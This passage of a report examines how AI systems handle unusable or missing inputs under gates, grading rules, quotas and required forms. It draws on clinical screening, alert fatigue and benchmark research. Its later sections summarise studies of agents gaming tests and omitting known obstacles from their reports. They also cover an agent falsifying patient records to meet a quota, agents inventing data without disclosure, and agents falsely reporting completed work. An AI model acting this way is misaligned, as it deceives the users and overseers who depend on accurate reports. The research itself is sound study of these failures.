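Here Σ measures how much the training images vary in each direction, so a difference counts for more where they hardly vary. The designer sets a maximum distance, often one that 95% of ordinary images satisfy, so the other 5% will fail the check. Other measures of similarity can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models to estimate how probable an image was under their training data. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on.

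### Gates and flags

When an input fails a check, the system can use a *gate*, which blocks the output, or a *flag*, which attaches a warning to it. If a photograph fails, a gate withholds the name, while a flag lets the recipient decide whether to use it.

A gate limits coverage. If it rejects 21% of photographs, the program can name someone in at most 79%, however good the matching is, so it cannot meet a quota of 900 in 1,000. Gates also make mistakes that are hard to detect. When a gate rejects a usable photograph, nobody learns what the answer would have been unless someone examines a sample of the rejected cases by hand. Cases that barely pass also look the same as cases that pass easily.

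Replacing a gate that blocks a name with a flag that only adds a warning is an easy concession under production pressure, because a flagged name still counts toward the total. The officer who reads the result, and who may also have a quota, must then decide whether to reject the name. The officer may never see the warning if one program passes the name to another that has no field for warnings.

Whether to block a recommendation or flag it should probably depend on whether a person could use the output. If the photograph to be assessed is missing, blocking is right because there is nothing to weigh. If an address is two and a half years old, an officer may be able to confirm it by telephone, so a recommendation flagged with the address's age is more useful than none.

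### Eye screening in Thai clinics

The best-known account of a strict gate in daily use is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). It describes the early use of a Google system that screened diabetic patients for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The researchers observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in two Thai provinces between November 2018 and August 2019, before and after the system arrived. The system is now long out of date, but the clinics' difficulties had little to do with the quality of the model.

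Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, and the results could take ten weeks. The new system was meant to give a result during the visit. Its designers had it reject any image below a set quality, to avoid wrong diagnoses. In the first six months it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images nurses submitted.

Much of the trouble came from lighting. Photographing a retina requires a dark room so that the pupil widens, but only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Nurses had always worked with somewhat dark or blurry pictures, which a human specialist could often still read. One nurse complained that she could read some of the blurry images that the system rejected.

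The study's rules initially required nurses to refer every patient with an ungradable image to an eye specialist. For some patients this meant a day off work and a long journey to a hospital, even if the nurse thought the photograph showed a healthy eye. One nurse estimated that 40% to 50% of patients declined to take part because they expected to have to go to the hospital. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part, to spare them the trip. Others spent time retaking or editing rejected images. The researchers later changed the rule so that specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

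Slow uploads made matters worse. Each image could take 60 to 90 seconds to reach Google's system over the internet, and patients had been queuing since early morning. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

A strict gate was defensible, since a missed case of retinopathy can lead to blindness. But the designers based the gate on what the model needed and left the clinics to deal with the rejections. In Chow's terms, they treated an abstention as a minor penalty when it could cost a patient a day's wages.

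Other screening programmes had paired the gate with a way to fix the input. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, tested a different system in the United States. The software alerted operators to poor images so that they could retake them, using eye drops to widen the pupil if necessary, and the system obtained usable images for 96.1% of participants. Darkening the room or using eye drops can raise coverage without the added errors that come with lowering the quality threshold.

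Google's system later performed well in Thailand. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases. Retina specialists who read the same images caught 84.8%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The sites referred 31.5% of patients, for suspected disease, poor vision or ungradable images, so a manager who counted only referrals could not tell which patients had suspected disease and which had unusable images.

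### Tests that remove the input

A language model can itself warn that an input is inadequate, and a simple way to test this is to remove information it needs to answer. OpenAI did this in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) by removing every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and giving its models the questions anyway. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

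The improvement was fragile. In its December 2025 system card (a safety report) for GPT-5.2, OpenAI wrote that the new model was more likely than its predecessor to invent answers about missing images. It traced much of the problem to prompts with strict output requirements, such as an instruction to reply only with a whole number. The model followed these requirements even though they left it no way to report that an image was missing. A test of missing inputs therefore needs to use the same output format as the deployed system.

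An absent image is also about the easiest bad input to notice. A replaced passage is harder, because the model receives a fluent text of the expected kind. The August 2026 experiment tested whether models withheld answers in that situation, not whether they reported the problem. On the trivia questions, a system following its five-version rule answered at most 1% of cases after the swap. An office receiving those blanks would know the system had abstained, but not that the office needed to find the right passage.

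Another failure occurs when an AI agent, which carries out tasks over many steps, finds that something it needs, such as a file, is missing, works around the gap and then delivers a report that doesn't mention it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes two tests in which the new models failed to mention such obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the problem, which it calls "blocker deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, repeats the card's summary that both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

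A model that invents a missing chart may not have noticed that the chart was missing. Better detection would not help an agent that finds a file missing but leaves this out of its report, because it has already detected the problem. The same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it appeared in the reasoning models that mentioned missing information more often than they withheld an answer.

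Instructions can narrow this gap. OpenAI reports that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This is encouraging for an office that controls its own prompts, since it can require every report to list missing inputs. But the flag then depends on text that a later operator could delete or contradict, perhaps while trying to make reports shorter.

The two GPT-6.2 models otherwise scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The omissions were therefore a specific regression that an overall score could have hidden. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can sometimes recognize a test. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs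 of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. An agent that reports missing files when it suspects a test may be less careful in ordinary use.

### When staff stop reading the flags

Adding more checks eventually makes each flag less informative. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 photographs are unusable, and that five checks each wrongly flag 5% of good photographs. If the mistakes are independent, a good photograph has a 0.95^5, or 77%, chance of passing all five. About 222 of the 980 good photographs then carry at least one flag. Even if the checks catch all 20 bad ones, only about 8% of the flagged photographs have anything wrong with them, so an officer who ignores every flag will usually be right.

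Hospitals have long had this problem, which they call *alert fatigue*. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and unsafe doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which doctors overrode 52.6%. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged about half appropriate. Doctors had learned to dismiss both allergy alerts, for which 92% of overrides were appropriate, and warnings about patients with weak kidneys, for which only 12% were.

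Repetition seems to matter more than workload. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder dropped by 30% with each additional reminder in a patient's visit, and it also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders rose. The researchers found no sign that workload had an effect, or that clinicians grew numb to a newly introduced alert over time. This suggests that people stop reading flags because the flags rarely contain anything new, and that an office can fix this without hiring more staff.

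One remedy is to let only serious flags interrupt the user. *Improving Acceptance of Computerized Prescribing Alerts in Ambulatory Care* (Shah, Seger and colleagues, 2006) describes software that interrupted doctors only for the more dangerous prescriptions and displayed other warnings without stopping their work. Over six months, 71% of 18,115 alerts did not interrupt anyone, and doctors accepted 67% of those that did. The face-matching office could similarly block the name when a photograph is missing or unreadable, and otherwise print the record's age in small type beside the name. It would still need to track how often each flag is right, because a manager under pressure to produce names could cite "alert fatigue" to drop flags that were working.

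## Why training and grading teach language models to answer

A language model may tend to answer every question even before an office gives it a quota. Developers compare models largely by tests that count right answers, and most of these tests give "I don't know" the same score as a mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is a main reason models still produce *hallucinations*, plausible but false statements. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

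### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns on average

1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

When a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper of the same name, gives the example of a stranger's birthday, which a random date matches about once in 365 tries. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guessed would score about 10 points despite giving about 3,640 wrong dates, while one that admitted ignorance would score zero.

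In Chow's terms, this kind of grading penalizes abstaining as much as an error, which lowers the threshold to zero and has the same effect as a quota of 100%. Kalai and colleagues prove that the result holds whatever the model believes about the right answer. If the list of possible answers is finite, at least one has some chance of being right, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

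Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ranking the models by right answers puts o4-mini first, although 76% of its answers were wrong, compared with 54% of the newer model's. The models differ in other ways, so guessing may not explain the whole gap.

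### Why there is something to guess about

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Further training, or *post-training*, then turns it into a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. They compare writing a true statement with the task of sorting statements into true and false, using a half-and-half mix of true statements and random errors. For a well-calibrated model,

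error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting,

apart from terms that are small when each question has many possible wrong answers. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't sort true dates from false ones unless it has seen them often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A finished language model does not have to make these errors. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often when it lacks an answer, but developers judge the result with tests that penalize that reply.

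### How benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten *benchmarks*, or standard tests, used in four influential public rankings in mid-2025. Nine graded each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The nine included multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software fix passes a set of tests.

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6 points, and one that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

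The survey covers only the most prominent tests. One of the four rankings belongs to a much larger collection that includes questions with "I don't know" as the correct answer, but its main table leaves those out. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, also reports calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. That figure doesn't measure whether a model declines to answer, since a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

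A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, tested whether such grading discourages developers from reducing errors. The researchers added a simple safeguard to four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether the answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the model gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the results on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with the wrong and abstained shares calculated from the published scores.

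| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the share of right answers for all four, so a developer who looked only at that share would reject it.

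### Objections to the argument

The proof identifies the best strategy for taking a test, which real models may not follow. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper he co-wrote, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". OpenAI also concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Benchmark scores affect models only through developers, who use them to choose training data, methods and finished models. Developers can resist the incentive to maximize these scores, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it got slightly fewer SimpleQA questions right than o4-mini.

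Better grading also cannot help much when a model has no indication that its answer is wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to answer only if it knew. In all ten trials it answered 2 or 3, though the word has one D. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

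Other critics object to the remedy of penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that users would abandon an assistant that said "I don't know" to 30% of their queries. He also argues that the change could sharply raise costs, according to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*. If he is right, consumers add to the production pressure, and a developer that resists it more than its rivals could lose business. The risk is probably smaller with buyers such as hospitals, which bear responsibility for wrong answers.

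Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained is crude because it leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess". Human raters do see such replies, and their preferences can also affect how readily a model answers.

### What human raters reward

In a common kind of post-training, raters compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. The developer then trains a *reward model*, a program that predicts these choices by giving each reply a score r. The usual formula is

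probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Suppose raters prefer a confident answer to a hedged one 60% of the time, perhaps because they can't check the facts. The confident answer then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The developer trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of a confident answer by exp(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that originally hedged 90% of the time would then hedge about 13% of the time. Actual training usually stops short of the ideal solution, but a mild preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model. If raters preferred honest hedging, the same process would make hedging more common instead.

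The evidence on whether raters favor confident answers is mixed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier research to argue that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that reward models learn this preference. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. That change is consistent with raters rewarding confidence, but the charts don't separate the effect of human ratings from other causes. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which training on human preferences reduced hallucinations.

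Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly with Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. In these models, training on preferences between pairs of replies improved abstention on most kinds of question. The next stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, made abstention worse.

### AbstentionBench

The Tülu results come from AbstentionBench, the test of unanswerable questions that Kirichenko and colleagues built in 2025. They reviewed 82 datasets, kept 17 and made three more by removing the background information from mathematics and science problems. The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to check whether a model abstains too often. They grouped the reasons for abstaining into six overlapping kinds.

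- Nobody knows the answer, and more detail would not help.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
- The answer depends on personal opinion or experience.
- The background lacks a necessary fact, such as the weight of the dog in the question about prednisone.
- The user's intention is unclear.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. It was correct on 88% of a sample that people had labelled, so small differences between the tested models' scores may not mean much. The main measure was *recall*, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained. The researchers also checked whether models abstained when they should have answered, and found that they rarely did.

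They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. No model did best on every dataset. Size made almost no difference on average. For example, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

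To isolate the effect of training a model to reason, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models their developers had started from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. The models often made up the missing information and then solved the completed problem.

Raising the limit on one reasoning model's thinking from 512 to 4,096 tokens (chunks of text) improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of unanswerable problems and worsened on another. The same experiment with OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. An instruction describing when to abstain improved abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, so part of the problem is the models' default behavior.

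Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward for correct answers causes the loss. To see how it could, suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gives one right answer, six wrong answers and one "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the average score is 0.125. A common training method makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The right answer is 0.875 above the average, while the wrong answers and the abstention are each 0.125 below it, so training discourages the abstention as much as each error.

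If a problem has no right answer and every attempt scores 0, the model learns nothing from it under this method. A model that answers unsolvable problems could therefore have learned that habit entirely from solvable ones. Developers who train only on solvable problems would never see the damage in their training scores.

### Noticing that a problem is unsolvable

A model might answer an unsolvable problem because it misses the flaw or because it notices the flaw and answers anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave five open reasoning models 1,000 mathematics problems that were unsolvable because, for instance, someone had deleted a key fact or the question itself. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked enough information, and let each model write up to 10,000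 tokens.

| Model | Abstained correctly | Invented an answer | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9% | 29.3% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.4% | 23.5% | 54.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35.0% | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 18.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.5% | 17.0% | 30.6% |

In many of the unfinished attempts, the model repeated itself, sometimes after writing that information was missing. All five models failed this way more often than they invented answers, so a count of invented answers alone would have missed the more common failure.

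The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. Of the attempts that had ended in an invented answer, 19% to 47% now produced a correct "I don't know", as did 53% to 85% of the unfinished attempts. When the researchers asked why the problem was unsolvable, the models explained it correctly in at least 81% of cases. That question tells the models that the problem has a flaw, so it measures whether they can find the flaw when told to look, not whether they had already found it.

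A different test avoided the hint by examining the numbers inside the model. The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal values x and converts it into a probability:

probability that the problem is unsolvable = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·x)).

The weights θ came from 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. On new problems, the probe became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end it was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models. The models' internal values therefore contained information about solvability that was often missing from their final answers. This doesn't prove that the models use the information, and the probe may partly detect odd wording left over from altering the problems.

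When the probe signalled an unsolvable problem, Liu and colleagues inserted a strict instruction not to guess and ended the reasoning. On a separate test set, this raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rate of correct abstention from 21% to 74% and lowered its accuracy on solvable problems from 70% to 67%. Ending the reasoning early without the instruction led the model to invent more answers than it did with no intervention.

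### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

All of these models are now old, and the strongest models of 2026 make fewer factual errors. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its *net score* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so there is no penalty for abstaining. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above zero. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, and the best model still scored 54.

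The table gives results for three models, calculated from Artificial Analysis's published scores. "Neither" includes abstentions and partly right answers. The GPT-5.5 figures, from April 2026, use the older, easier questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
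| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | about 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. If graders deducted more than about half a point for each wrong answer, Gemini 4 Carbon would rank above Claude Fable 5.1. The grading rule that Kalai and colleagues criticized in 2025 can therefore still change which model comes first.

Artificial Analysis also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it didn't get right. This was about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A low rate doesn't make a model useful. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for a model with only about a billion parameters.

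The 2025 finding that guessing scores better on average than abstaining under right-or-wrong grading still holds. Such grading remains common, though a prominent test now penalizes errors. Newer grading can be stricter about false statements without rewarding abstention. In Artificial Analysis's test of legal work, for example, a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit, the same as a blank page would.

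The finding that reasoning training reduces abstention applies to particular models, not to all of them. Gpt-5-thinking-mini is a reasoning model, yet it abstained on more than half of SimpleQA. However, progress on factual questions may not carry over to defective ones, because SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test whether a model knows a fact, while much of AbstentionBench tests whether it notices that a question is defective. The GPT-6.2 models' failure to report obstacles such as missing files suggests that some current systems still detect problems without reporting them.

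It is also unclear how model size affects abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no effect, but Liu and colleagues found that larger models abstained more often in each family they tested. The two studies used different models and questions, and Liu and colleagues explicitly offered "I don't know" as a reply. OpenAI points out that it is sometimes easier for a small model to identify questions it can't answer. A model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in that language, while one with a little ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

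### A default tendency to answer

These tests typically give a model one question at a time, with no daily total to reach and no manager asking for more names. The results show a default tendency to answer, which varies greatly between models, but they cannot show how a model would respond to a quota. Testing that would require giving the same model the same cases with and without a quota.

How often a model answers by default limits how much a quota could change. O4-mini answered 99% of SimpleQA questions without any demand for output, so a quota could hardly have raised that share. Gemini 4 Carbon gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about 37% of the AA-Omniscience questions. If an office required it to answer every question, most of the added answers would be to questions on which it had abstained.

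## What targets, deadlines and required formats do to a deployed model

Even after training, a model can come under production pressure each time someone gives it a task. It may come from a number in the instructions, a measure of the model's performance, or a form with no place for "cannot say". Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover all three, but they nearly always test one task at a time rather than a day's caseload.

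### Asking for a minimum number

In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open models to list items in 558 real documents, such as the requests in an email or the drugs in a medical case report. Human annotations gave the number of true items in each document. Some prompts gave no number, while others included a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the required output, which set a minimum of three or five entries. The table covers documents that had fewer true items than the number requested.

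| Condition | Lists longer than the true count |
|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% |
| "Up to" three or five items | 42.7% |
| Minimum stated in the schema | 55.4% |
| Stated minimum, plus a line saying fewer is fine | 31.0% |
| Minimum enforced by software | 90.1% |
| Enforced minimum, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

When required to list at least three items from an email containing one request, a model returned the request, a sentence that asked for nothing, and the sender's sign-off. Most of the padding was real text like this, and about half of the extra entries would pass a check for whether they appeared in the source. The minimum did not lengthen lists when a document already contained enough items, just as a quota has no effect on a threshold that already lets enough cases through.

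The line in the prompt saying that fewer items were fine removed the padding effect on average, but the models then missed 24.3% of the true items, compared with 17.0% when the prompt gave no number. Automatic retries increased padding. Software that checks outputs against a schema often returns an error message when a list is too short and asks again. For one Qwen model, a single retry raised the padded share of resubmitted lists from 10% to 69%. When the same model wrote out its reasoning first, it mentioned the shortfall in its reasoning for 88% to 89% of the lists it padded.

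A stated number can also change what a model reports even when nobody demands a minimum. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 passages by learners of English and told them how many errors each passage supposedly contained. Raising the stated number from two below the true count to two above it made the four GPT and Claude models report 3.3 to 3.7 more errors. The two Gemini models' counts hardly changed but were too low throughout. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when it was given no number. When told there were six, it reported the same error and made up five more.

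### Managers and deadlines

Ordinary workplace messages can have a similar effect, especially if nobody has written the rules down. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, an agent at a simulated Hong Kong investment firm had to email clients, and only 14 of the 415 people in its records were eligible. A manager sent six messages asking for more recipients. When the agent's instructions listed the eligibility rules, it emailed ineligible people in four of 15 runs (two, according to the paper's abstract). When the instructions left the rules out, it did so in 13 of 15 runs and reached up to 220 people.

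That comparison measures the effect of written rules under pressure. The experiment had no condition that left out both the rules and the pressure, so nobody can tell how many of the 13 violations the manager's messages caused. The main model, deepseek-chat, is also old.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* tested research agents with and without an instruction not to stop or report failure, keeping everything else the same. The agents replaced missing data with invented data about equally often, in 57.1% of 63 runs with the instruction and 55.6% without it. However, undisclosed fabrication was much more common with the instruction. In this report's terms, the pressure mainly suppressed the flag, while the agents already failed to abstain in most runs without it.

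Deadlines have had less study. *Late but Valuable* (2026) varied how many requests reached a model at once. When the model reasoned before answering, about 79% of its answers were valid and on time with eight requests at once, but only 1.4% were with 56. Answers without reasoning always met the deadline. An office with more cases than its computers can handle would therefore have a reason to turn reasoning off. The experiment measured lateness and the quality of decisions, but it did not measure abstention.

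Pressure can also make a model refer decisions to someone else more often. *GAIN* (2026) tested decisions in which following a rule conflicted with reaching a goal, and gave the model the option to refer them. Different social and personal pressures raised GPT-5's referral rate from 31.3% to between 54% and 72%. The same pressures reduced people's compliance with the rule from 71.8% to between 42% and 52%. The pressures did not include an output quota, but the results are a reason not to assume that models give in to pressure as people do.

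### Performance measures

An agent with access to files and tools that falls short of a target can alter records as well as guess. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 scenarios in which an agent could reach its target by breaking a rule. In one, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file were eligible. The honest course was to invite 30 and miss the quota. One model altered the other patients' records so that those patients appeared eligible.

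Each scenario had two versions. The *mandated* version told the agent to make sure it reached the target. The *incentivised* version stated the target and its importance but did not order the agent to reach it. Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as a violation. Scores of 3 to 5 were for deliberate acts, from exploiting a weak check to falsifying data, while careless mistakes scored lower. The table shows five of the 12 models in the revised 2026 version of the study.

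| Model | Violations, incentivised | Violations, mandated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Across all 12 models and the 473 pairs of runs that finished, the violation rate was about 34% in the mandated versions and 29% in the incentivised ones. On average, ordering the agents to achieve the result led to only slightly more violations than telling them it was important. Both versions contained a target, so the study can't show how often the agents would have broken the rules without one.

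Most of the models could recognize the violations afterwards. When Li and colleagues asked each model to judge its own runs, seven of the 11 models with violations called at least 82% of their violations unethical. The violation rate also depended on the setting. In two scenarios with nearly the same statistical task, models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

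In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a stricter definition of a violation that needed no judge. They changed the automated tests for programming tasks to contradict the written description of what the program should do, and told the models to follow the description. Any program that passed the tests therefore broke the instructions. On one set of tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time and o3 49%.

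When the models could stop and flag a faulty task for a human, GPT-5's violation rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option slightly lowered the models' performance on the original, solvable tasks. Prompt wording also had a large effect. On simpler tasks, loose prompts produced violation rates above 85% for both OpenAI models. A strict prompt, which told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, reduced the rates to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

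These models are now old, but newer ones still vary widely. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under six kinds of pressure. It counted only reports that misled the user about what the agent had done, so an agent could fail and say so without penalty. Among the runs that the automated judge could classify, the share with misleading reports was 0% for Claude Opus 5, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

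One kind of pressure was a limit on how many searches an agent could make, which is more like a shortage of time than a minimum output. In one task with this limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its searches, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. More of the misleading reports occurred with authority orders and broken tools or files than with search limits, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the counts do not establish what each kind of pressure caused.

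More pressure doesn't necessarily produce better work. *EAIR* (2026) compared mild and strong pressure on customer-service agents built on ten models. Average compensation payments rose from $62.83 under mild pressure to $71.96 under strong pressure, both above the $40 limit, but the agents met their service target only 7.3% of the time in both conditions.

### Forms without a place for "cannot say"

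A required field can have as much effect as an explicit target. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models a social media post with its like and reply counts but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in free text, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required an answer in every field. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction.

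| Model | Free text | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 abstained almost perfectly until the form gave it no way to abstain. Haiku and Opus had low rates in the last column because they usually refused to fill in the form and wrote an explanation instead. Software that expects a completed form would probably treat that refusal as a crash, so an operator who looked only at error logs might replace the more honest model.

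The type of field also matters. In a second test, the models had to describe a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a mood from the permitted list in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation for the text field, writing instead that none was available. When Usman supplied the transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals were not due to general caution. An instruction not to guess the public's mood could not replace a better form, because it made no difference for four of six models when the fields were compulsory.

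Adding an option such as "insufficient evidence" helps only if the model uses it in the right cases. The nine open models that Usman tested mostly ignored it. Earlier models had similar trouble with multiple-choice questions. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the right answer with "None of the above", and apart from two versions of GPT-4o, no model chose that option more than 48.5% of the time.

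Giving a model the option to abstain can also make it abstain too often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false questions. Three models then abstained on 34.5% of them, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. Adding an unrelated word instead had a similar effect, which suggests that many of these abstentions had little to do with uncertainty. The same change made little difference on multiple-choice questions.

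### A compulsory "suspect" field

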